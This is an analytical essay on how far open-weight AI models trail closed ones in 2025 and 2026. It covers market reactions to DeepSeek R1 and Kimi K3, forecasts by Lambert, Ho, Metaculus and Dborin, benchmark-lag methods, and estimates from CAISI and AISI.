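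None of this shows that lower prices caused the spending. Companies had announced Stargate before most investors had heard of R1. Models also became more useful, and reasoning models and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) use many more tokens per task than a chatbot, as Taboga acknowledges. The big technology companies may also have been afraid of falling behind each other. Any of these could have raised spending even if prices had not fallen, and spending might have grown even faster if models had stayed as inefficient as they were in 2024. To show a Jevons effect, someone would have to estimate how much AI people would have bought at the old prices, and nobody has done so. The evidence supports only the conclusion that DeepSeek's savings were not large enough, or did not spread in the right way, to outweigh everything else that was pushing demand up.

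### Kimi K3, eighteen months later

DeepSeek's other releases in 2025 caused no comparable fall. The analyst Khandabattu, quoted in Vietnam Star, said the market saw them as a "continuation and consolidation". The next shock came on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot presented Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the end of the month. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

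This time the reaction was immediate. Taboga sets the two episodes side by side, using one trading day for R1 and two for K3:

| | R1, 24 to 27 January 2025 | K3, 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
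| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

The market as a whole fell by almost the same amount after K3 as after R1, but the heaviest losses moved from chip companies to Moonshot's Chinese rivals. Taboga attributes the difference to price. R1 cost a small fraction of what o1 did. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used so many tokens that running the whole Intelligence Index on it cost only 29% less. Investors therefore had little reason to think that AI needed fewer chips, but good reason to doubt companies like Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the best open model until then. Alibaba and Tencent also make open models but earn their money elsewhere, and neither fell much more than 1%.

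Many commentators nevertheless gave the same explanation for the fall in US chip stocks as they had in January 2025. According to InternetUA's summary of a Wall Street Journal article, *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), investors feared that cheaper Chinese models would reduce demand for expensive computing power. On 17 July Apple briefly overtook Nvidia as the world's most valuable company, and Bloomberg linked this to fears that spending on AI infrastructure was near its peak, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

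Chip shares were under other pressures too, though. InternetUA reports that the semiconductor index lost about 10% over the whole week. If this is the same index as Taboga's, it had lost more than 4% before K3 appeared. Taboga also lists the earnings season and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran among the possible causes, and does not separate their effects from K3's.

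Within days Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers, because it did not have enough computing capacity to serve them.

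## Predictions that the gap would widen again, 2025 to 2026

Some forecasters expected open models to fall further behind mainly because their developers, like Moonshot, had less computing capacity. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers of open models, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If more compute makes better models, a disadvantage of that size should eventually show in the models' performance. Forecasters made the clearest predictions of this between February and April 2026, when open models had been keeping up for more than a year.

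### Lambert's forecasts

Nathan Lambert works on open models at the research institute Ai2 and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, so he had no obvious motive to be pessimistic. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wrote on 17 February that the gap was holding steady at about six months. He thought the most likely outcome "by far" was that the best open models would keep trailing by six to nine months. He gave no percentage or end date.

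He thought open models could take the lead only through a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training or a way for developers to merge expert models they had trained separately. If that happened, he expected it to happen in China, where laboratories build openly on each other's work.

Two months later, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he went further, writing that he expected American closed laboratories to "clearly draw ahead", again without numerical odds. One reason was that developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, and Anthropic and OpenAI can draw data from millions of such tasks that users run in their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Another was that he expected Chinese open-model laboratories to have trouble raising funds, perhaps as soon as late 2026, and their models to show the effects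 three to nine months later.

Lambert (2026) added in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that programming is easy to catch up on because so much code is public, but that closed laboratories were moving into accounting, law and healthcare, where most of the useful data is private. Closed laboratories also pay very high prices for new training environments, which followers buy later at a steep discount. Lambert concluded that followers can keep up on older tasks but struggle when the frontier moves to new ones.

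He admitted that the record so far did not support him. Given how much more closed laboratories could spend, he found it surprising that their lead had not already grown, and he wondered whether the logarithmic relation between compute and performance might explain it. It could. Suppose a model's score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute, C:

score = a + b × log₁₀ C

On this formula, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute stays b points behind, whether the two spend $10 million and $100 million or $1 billion and $10 billion. The gap widens only if the compute ratio grows or if something else changes in favour of closed developers, as Lambert expected private data to do.

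### Ho on a tenfold disadvantage

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, considered three ways in which laboratories with little compute might make up for it. They could invent better methods, copy the methods of the leaders, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. He pointed out that each helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. One can write his argument as

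remaining disadvantage = 10 / (i × s × d)

where i, s and d are the advantages in efficiency that the followers get from invention, from copying ("spillovers") and from distillation. A value of 1 means that both sides benefit equally.

Ho put it at no more than about 1. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to use less compute, and DeepSeek had found some clever ways to do so. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and some methods, such as the Transformer design behind all these models, save more compute in larger training runs. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

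Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies followed o1 within months. Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change employers, for example from OpenAI to Mistral. But other researchers move to the richer laboratories, which can also read open developers' papers. Even a follower who learned every secret on release day would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would keep improving its own models during that time. Ho therefore thought s was not much above 1.

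Distillation was the followers' best chance of keeping up. It takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into another model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Ho guessed that distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold. He acknowledged that his evidence was weak, because some of it concerned the amount of training data and some the size of the model, and the savings differed enormously between benchmarks. The model being trained also can't be too small. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored only 28.9%.

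With invented values of i = 1, s = 1.5 and d = 4, the remaining disadvantage is 10 / 6, or about 1.7. This fits Ho's conclusion that such laboratories "probably can't" fully make up for having a tenth of the compute. He didn't rule out that they could, especially if there was another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

He forecast that the gap between Chinese and American models was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. He thought it might grow, because American companies were building data centres with millions of chips while export controls held China back, and because laboratories with the best models could soon use them to speed up their own research. He quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu, who had said that the gap might in fact already be widening. He was less sure about open models, because their position also depends on which companies publish their weights.

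### The Metaculus question on a frontier open model

Few people gave numerical odds on parity. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* on Metaculus for 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gives what appear to be the community's forecasts from a few days before the end of 2024.

| 1 January of | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
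|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 5% (average for late 2023) | No | 0.003 |
| 2025 | 15% | Yes | 0.72 |
| 2026 | 25% | annulled | – |

The figure for 2024 comes from the community's "baseline" score of 91.8. Metaculus calculates this score as 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability given to what happened, so 91.8 corresponds to a steady forecast of about 94.5% for No.

The forecasters did very badly on 2025, probably because they misjudged how Metaculus would apply the word "frontier". They can hardly have misjudged the technology, because only a few days remained. On a related question, Metaculus forecasters gave Meta, Mistral and all "other" developers together a 4.4% chance of having the best score on MMLU on the same date. They must have thought that a model could count as frontier without being the best, and Metaculus evidently took an even more generous view than most of them.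 FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that no open-weight model has ever held first place outright on the broad composite indices. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3, released in the last week of 2024, only reached a level that closed models had passed three and a half months earlier.

The 18 forecasters on a conditional version of the question, which assumed that no AI won a coding competition in 2024, did little better. They put the chance at 20%, and Metaculus resolved that question as Yes too.

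Metaculus annulled the question on 21 October 2025, so the annulment is not evidence of how open models stood in January 2026. Under a strict definition the answer would have been No, because the best open model was nine points behind GPT-5.2 on the Intelligence Index at the turn of the year. The forecast for 2028 was 30%, only slightly more than for 2026, so these forecasters did not expect open models to gain much ground between those dates. By contrast, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the lag to zero to get the date in its title.

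### Seventeen benchmarks, and a lag that grew after R1

The best evidence for a widening gap is the independent analysis that put open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Its researchers, who also run the private test WeirdML, found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

They measured it as follows:

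1. Mark a series of threshold scores on each benchmark, usually at every 5%.
2. For each threshold, find the first closed model and the first open model to cross it.
3. Count the months between the two releases, and enter the result at the date of the open one.
4. If the same two models cross several thresholds on one benchmark, count them once.
5. Reject the result if the benchmark never tested some other model that would probably have crossed first and changed the gap significantly.

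For example, o1-preview was the first closed model to cross the threshold on some benchmarks and R1 was the first open one, so each of those benchmarks gives a lag of 4.3 months for January 2025. The researchers collected about 110 such results and drew two smoothed curves through them, one for public benchmarks and one for private ones.

The two curves have nearly the same shape but share no benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the rise after R1 is an accident of the data. The rise also agrees with the waits on Epoch AI's index, which went from four months for o1-preview to more than eight for o3 and GPT-5. But R1 was the low point, so any trend measured from it will go up. It arrived when reasoning was new and inexpensive to copy, and the gap would probably have lengthened somewhat afterwards even if nothing else had changed.

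The lags are not quite comparable with those in most other estimates, because a strong open model can cross several thresholds at once. Suppose different closed models crossed 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% in June, August, October and December, and no open model reached any of these scores until one got 50% the following March. The method would record gaps of nine, seven, five and three months, an average of six, though the open model's score was only three months behind the frontier. The researchers chose this method because they wanted to know how long each gap had lasted before an open model closed it. One result for Kimi K2.5 came out at ten months because the model crossed several thresholds at once.

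Several other biases also lengthen the lag:

- The first model to cross a threshold often had a lucky run. Benchmarks tend to test more closed models than open ones, so the closed side has more chances to be lucky.
- Private tests of Chinese models often run on other companies' servers, which can lower the scores.
- OpenAI had some access to the private mathematics test FrontierMath, and developers of closed models may have seen questions from the ARC-AGI puzzles when testers sent them through their programming interfaces.

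On the other hand, all developers train on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks measure, and the researchers suspect that developers of open models do this more. If they are right, open models may be even further behind in ordinary work than on private tests.

The scores also vary in quality. Only six of the 17 benchmarks had a single independent tester who ran every model under comparable conditions. Four relied largely on scores from developers or other contributors, and the other seven were in between. The self-reported scores are mostly from 2023 and 2024, so the early part of the curve is the least reliable.

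Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, made most of the decisions in the fifth step. It judged whether a missing model would have changed each result and wrote down its reasons, which the researchers published with the data and code. The researchers also reviewed its judgements and overruled some, always to accept a result that Claude had rejected. The published reasons make the selection easier to check than an expert's private judgement, but the selection is somewhat lopsided because nobody removed a result that Claude had wrongly accepted. It isn't clear whether this makes the estimated lag longer or shorter, since each added result could show a long lag or a short one.

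### How SemiAnalysis found the opposite trend

In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues reported that open models were catching up about twice as fast in each new era. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic), each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long an open model took to match the first important closed model of each era. In their account, a closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, other laboratories work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next advance.

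The result depends a good deal on which closed model starts the clock:

| Era | Their starting model, and its open match | Months | Another reasonable starting model | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo; Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 | GPT-4; Llama 3.1 405B | 16 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview; R1-0528 | 8.5 | o1 (full version); R1-0528 | 5.7 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5; Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | GPT-5.2; GLM-5.2 | 6 |

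If the time is measured from the alternative models instead, it falls sharply once, from 16 months to 5.7, and then stays at about six. Cloutier and colleagues report the six-month figure themselves. They chose Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the start of reliable agents, though GPT-5.2 did better on their tests. The choice is defensible, but the halving in the latest era depends on it. Three eras also give only two ratios, which is very little evidence for a trend.

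The two analyses give similar lags for 2026 but differ on early 2025. For 2026, Cloutier and colleagues found a lag of 4.8 to 6 months, using mostly recent benchmarks in programming, web research and customer service, and the 17-benchmark study found four to six months on its public tests. For early 2025, the threshold method counts R1 as having closed many of o1-preview's leads in 4.3 months, so the lag is shortest in January 2025 and longer afterward. SemiAnalysis instead counts the 8.5 months until R1's May update, so the 4.8-month lag in 2026 looks like an improvement.

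The threshold method and the SemiAnalysis trend also count different models. Open models took longer to pass o3 and GPT-5 than to pass o1-preview, which raises the lag in the threshold method but doesn't affect the SemiAnalysis trend, because neither o3 nor GPT-5 started an era. Open models may really have become faster at catching the first model of an era and slower at catching later ones.

Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own agentic tests. Lambert had predicted something like this in April, when he wrote that closed models have useful qualities that current benchmarks don't measure.

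### Government estimates

On 1 May 2026, the American testing centre CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the frontier, the longest official estimate of the gap. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI also used item response theory to score the models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

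A faulty set-up probably does not explain why CAISI's figures differ from DeepSeek's, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one of the public tests. CAISI had also committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. But a few of those benchmarks account for much of the eight-month lag. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on abstract puzzles, cybersecurity and a private test of rewriting programs in other languages. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight, and giving mathematics more weight would have produced a shorter lag.

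British estimates were slightly lower. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months, based on other people's data. On 4 June 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) quoted an estimate of perhaps five to seven months from Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official. The institute's own cyber tests in July gave four to seven months.

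AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also shows that the gap varies with the length of the task. On 70 narrow exercises, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a five-month-old frontier model. But in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Early evidence on this came in August, when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. It was the best open model they had seen at developing attacks on software, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

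Politicians have used similar numbers less carefully. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said in 2025 that America was "maybe three to six months ahead", according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying six to nine months. The podcast's own figure for late 2026 is six and a half months across dozens of tests, although America has roughly 16 times China's computing power.

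### How the forecasts stood in late 2026

Lambert's February forecast of a six-to-nine-month lag was partly right. CAISI's eight months and the 80,000 Hours figure fall within his range, while Epoch AI's average of four months and SemiAnalysis's 4.8 months fall below it. Lambert named no test, so none of these figures is enough on its own to judge his forecast.

His April prediction that closed laboratories would draw ahead has no deadline, so it can't be tested. For a while it looked wrong. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, and a September report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, put the best open model only three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But The Korea Times reported in *As world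 debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) that Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth place by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models.

By late November the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of that 18-point gap comes from a change of tests in October. Open models can also be many points behind but only a few months behind when closed models have just made a large advance. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only about three months behind at the beginning of December.

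Ho's forecast that the gap would not narrow much runs until at least April 2028. Lambert's warning about funding is also unresolved. The first serious delays at Chinese laboratories came in November 2026, reportedly because of chips and distillation rather than money.

### Nine months behind: a forecast not yet due

In late November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models, which had been three to six months behind, might fall as much as nine months behind. It named no source for the nine-month estimate and gave no date or test for it.

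One reason was access to chips. Chinese developers had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which export controls on the chips did not prevent. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for such rentals above the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Operators already offering them have 90 days to get a licence, so the full effect may not appear before mid-February 2027.

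Anonymous sources described the likely consequences to Reuters, in a report The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot rents much of its compute overseas. It expected that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the gap between its major releases from the usual six months to 12 or more, and one source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

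The other reason was that distillation had become harder. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and both it and OpenAI had begun to block such use. The Reuters sources said these defences had already slowed Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot had started distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead.

That counts against Lambert's bet in April that changes in distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models. It fits Ho's argument much better, because distillation was the only one of his three routes that saved followers a lot of compute. But Moonshot's switch to other teacher models suggests that blocking distillation works only if all the leading companies do it. Moonshot also denied in July that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. Chinese use of distillation extends far beyond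 the frontier laboratories. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 documents in which companies and universities train smaller, specialised models on American models' answers. Losing access to American models would hurt those projects without changing the lag at the frontier.

Whether nine months would be a large change depends on the measure. By CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was already eight months behind in the spring. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Nine months is about 274 days, so without a better open model the lag would reach nine months after another

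274 − 64 = 210 days

or on 2 June 2027, close to the date that the Reuters source gave for Kimi K4. On that count the forecast could come true through waiting alone, if neither GLM-5.5 nor any other Chinese open model beats Kimi K3.1 Pro before then. If it means that new Chinese models will be nine months behind on the day they come out, it requires a much larger change.

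## The extrapolation that put parity on 3 December 2026

On 22 June 2026, Jamie Dborin extrapolated a trend to predict, in the title of a post, that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December of that year. Dborin is a founder of Doubleword (formerly TitanML), which sells services for running models, so it has a commercial interest in good open ones. The contrasting warning, that Chinese models might fall nine months behind, came five months after his post.

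### A falling line and a flat one

Dborin started from a chart circulating on Twitter that showed how far open models lagged on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December 2026. He joked that readers should cash in their pensions and spend the remaining months on an island.

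Dborin did not endorse the date, because it came from a single index. Artificial Analysis also publishes results for individual benchmarks, and he repeated the calculation for 18 of them. The average lag across the 18 barely changed over the period, staying at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. He concluded that one could predict parity by Christmas or a steady five-month lag, depending on the measure.

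The two results are compatible, because the lag on a composite index is not the average of the lags on its parts. Take an invented index that gives coding and science equal weight:

| | Closed models gain per month | Lag of open models | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 points | 1 month | 4 points |
| Science | 1 point | 9 months | 9 points |
| Average | 2.5 points | 5 months | 6.5 points |

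The average lag is five months. But closed models gain 2.5 points a month on the index as a whole, so they were 6.5 points lower, at the open models' level, only 6.5 / 2.5 = 2.6 months ago. In general, if closed models improve steadily on each test,

lag on the index = Σ(w × g × L) / Σ(w × g)

where w is a test's weight, g is the monthly gain of closed models on it, and L is the lag on that test. The index therefore counts a lag more heavily where closed models are improving fastest. Dborin noted that much of the overall improvement had been in coding, which was also where open models had caught up. That could be enough to pull the composite lag down while the average stayed flat.

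The data also don't support a forecast precise to the day. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates lags from the same index. A straight line through its lags for DeepSeek-V3 (9.8 months in December 2024) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (2.2 months in April 2026) reaches zero in September 2026. A line through V3 and GLM-5.2 (3.4 months in June 2026) reaches zero in late March 2027. A curve in which the lag shrinks by the same percentage every month fits V3 and GLM-5.2 equally well, but it never reaches zero and gives a lag of about 2.4 months on 3 December 2026.

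The early points are the least reliable, and they largely determine the slope. Version 4.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced six days before Dborin's post, uses tests hard enough for the models of 2026. Models from 2023 and early 2024 score so close to the bottom that their order can be due to chance. The creator of the web page left out Solar Mini, a small model, because the index placed it above Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, which were clearly stronger when Solar Mini came out.

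### How fast open models would have had to move

Let s(t) be the date on which closed models reached the level that open models have on day t. The lag is then

L(t) = t − s(t)

and its rate of change is

L′ = 1 − s′, so s′ = 1 − L′

Here s′ is the number of months of closed-model progress that open models cover per month. The lag stays the same if s′ is 1 and falls if s′ is greater than 1.

Suppose that open models were 3.4 months behind on the day of Dborin's post. From then until 3 December was 5.4 months. To draw level, open models had to make up the 3.4 months and also match everything that closed models achieved in the meantime:

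s′ = (5.4 + 3.4) / 5.4 ≈ 1.6

or about 1.6 months of closed progress per month. (Dborin's fitted line need not pass exactly through the latest lag, so this is an illustration, not his own figure.)

What this speed demands depends on how fast closed models were improving at the time that open models are now passing through. If C is the best closed score and O the best open score, then O(t) = C(s), and therefore

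s′ = O′(t) / C′(s)

When closed models improve slowly, a small gain in an open model equals many months of closed progress. This helped open models in 2024 because, according to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI had built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter. At the pace of closed progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index equaled almost five months of that progress.

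By 2026 no such slow stretch remained. Closed models had been gaining about 1.1 points a month on that index, so a speed of 1.6 required open models to gain about 1.8 points a month. The best open score in Epoch AI's table rose 5.8 points in the nine months from Qwen3-235B-Thinking to Kimi K2.6, or about 0.65 a month. The real rate may have been somewhat higher, since the table has no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but open models would still have had to improve much faster.

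Catching up also gets harder as the gap shrinks. A laboratory a year behind can copy proven methods and train on the answers of better models, but it has nobody to copy once it draws level. If training a new model takes about three months, as Ho estimated, copying alone would tend to leave a follower about that far behind. Some open models have come closer because their developers made part of the progress themselves. To close the last two or three months, they would have to make nearly all of it themselves, with much less compute.

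A single release can still be much faster than 1.6. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, less than four weeks after Dborin's post, scored 57. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 60 to Claude Fable 5, which had been in first place since 9 June, and no earlier closed model had reached 57. Kimi K3 was 37 days behind when Moonshot announced it, and would be 52 days behind if the weights came out on the last day of July. A straight line from 3.4 months in June to zero in December puts the gap at 79 days at the end of July, so for a few weeks open models were ahead of the schedule that Dborin had dismissed.

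Open models had covered about three months of closed progress in six weeks. But their rate of progress, s′, is zero until a better open model comes out. One fast release was not enough to reach parity, because Anthropic, OpenAI and others kept releasing stronger models.

### Ninety-three days behind

Raschka published his measurements on 3 December 2026, the date Dborin's extrapolation had given for parity. News about cryptography that day had made him curious about how far behind open models were, and he wasn't checking Dborin's forecast.

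| Model | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (open) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

No open model had reached the frontier. The best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 31 points and about three months behind. Amazon had released the weights of Ergo, the best American open model, two days earlier, within the predicted week. Ergo was 45 points below Fable 5.2 and nearly six months behind, almost twice Kimi's lag.

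The lag on 3 December may look long because the latest open release, Kimi's on 4 November, was already 29 days old. Measuring on the day of that release is more favourable to the forecast, but the lag was still 64 days, compared with the 18 days the straight line predicted for that date.

Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index because it puts old and new models on one scale. The Intelligence Index no longer did so by November, when its latest version had scores for only the newest models. Globaia, a website that charts the AI race, stopped using the Intelligence Index that month for this reason.

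Artificial Analysis introduced the Progress Index, modelled on Epoch AI's index, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The Progress Index covers the main language models released since November 2022. Artificial Analysis also moved its chart of open and closed models to the new index. Artificial Analysis' *AIトレンド*, an older Japanese copy of the chart's page, still shows the chart on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. Anyone continuing the line that Dborin had extended would therefore have to change scales.

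The change of scale also affects the trend. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and the lag then rose to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 before falling to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A line drawn through these four releases in December would have given little reason to expect parity soon.

Dborin's flat average, a steady lag of just under five months, came closer. It is longer than Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag and a little longer than the four months Epoch AI measured for early 2026, but the error is one or two months. The comparison is rough, because a fair test would repeat his calculation on the same 18 benchmarks.

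### Version 5 of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis revised the Intelligence Index seven times between Dborin's post and 3 December, counting small corrections. The largest revision was version 5, on 28 October. The best open model had been 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3, IT之家 reports, and was 12 points behind on version 5. These scores show how the distance moved over the year:

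| Date (2026) | Version | Best closed model | Best open model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 17 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 (weights promised) | 3 |
| 28 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 (weights promised) | 12 |
| late November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

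The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In October, Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. IT之家 put the highest score among models with published weights at 32, shared by GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If open-weight means the weights are already published, the gap on 28 October was 26 points. It fell to 12 a week later, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights.

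Artificial Analysis had begun explaining the change in early September. It released parts of version 5 early in two interim versions, and said the first, version 4.2, had "more private test sets to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis (2026)). It dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because the best models were already answering nearly all the questions correctly. When it announced version 4.3, it said the update continued the move to version 5 and that each change was justified on its own merits.

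IT之家 reports that 60% of version 5's weight rests on private test sets or hidden answers. The weights in Artificial Analysis' methodology add up to that figure if five tests count as private: AA-Briefcase (long office projects, 15%), AutomationBench (office software, 5%), FrontierCode 2.0 (programming, 15%), CritPt (physics research, 10%) and AA-Omniscience (knowledge and avoiding false answers, 15%). But four of the five were already in version 4.3, where they made up 45% of the weight, so version 5 raised the private share by 15 percentage points.

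It also replaced a large part of the index:

| Removed or reduced | Weight lost | Added | Weight gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | 10% | FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 15% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 10% | Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work on a computer) | 15% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | HLE-Diamond (1,000 hard academic questions) | 10% |
| GDP.pdf (long PDF documents), halved | 5% | | |
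| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 5% | | |

FrontierCode 2.0, the only new private test, consists of 132 changes to real open-source projects. A model's code has to pass tests and meet criteria for whether the project's maintainers would accept it. If it fails any essential criterion, it scores zero on that task.

### An old gap or a moved goal

IT之家 took the first view, that the gap had been there all along. It said version 5 removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public questions. The study of 17 public and private benchmarks supports this in general, since it found open models much further behind on the private ones.

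The individual scores fit this explanation less well. IT之家 itself names HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science as the tests with the most glaring gaps, and neither belongs to the private 60%. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. At a weight of 10%, that difference accounts for 3.1 points of the 12-point gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. If Opus 5.5 did as well as Astra, this test accounts for another 4.4 points. Together, these two public tests could account for as much as 7.5 of the 12 points.

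Open models did better on the new private test than one would expect if their scores depended mainly on public questions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than all of them, so the best closed model still led, but open models did not trail closed models in general.

Difficulty probably explains more than secrecy. In August, the newsletter datamager analysed Artificial Analysis's data and found only two tests that were still harder than the best models could comfortably handle. Scores bunch together on easy tests. With the formula from item response theory, and α = 0.2 as before, take two models whose abilities differ by five points:

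| Test | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (15 and 20 points below their abilities) | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| Hard (difficulty halfway between them) | 62% | 38% | 24 points |

Both rows cover the same models, so a gap of 3 points on an old index and one of 12 points on a new index can reflect the same difference in ability.

There is direct evidence that version 5 spread scores further apart. Some models can be run at several levels of effort, which use more or less computing on a task. The gap between the highest and lowest settings of Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5, and the gap for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. If Kimi's distance from the leader had grown in the same proportion, it would have gone from 3 points to between 4 and 6. The wider spread therefore explains at most half of Kimi's 12-point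 gap on version 5, and the new subject matter is the most likely cause of the rest.

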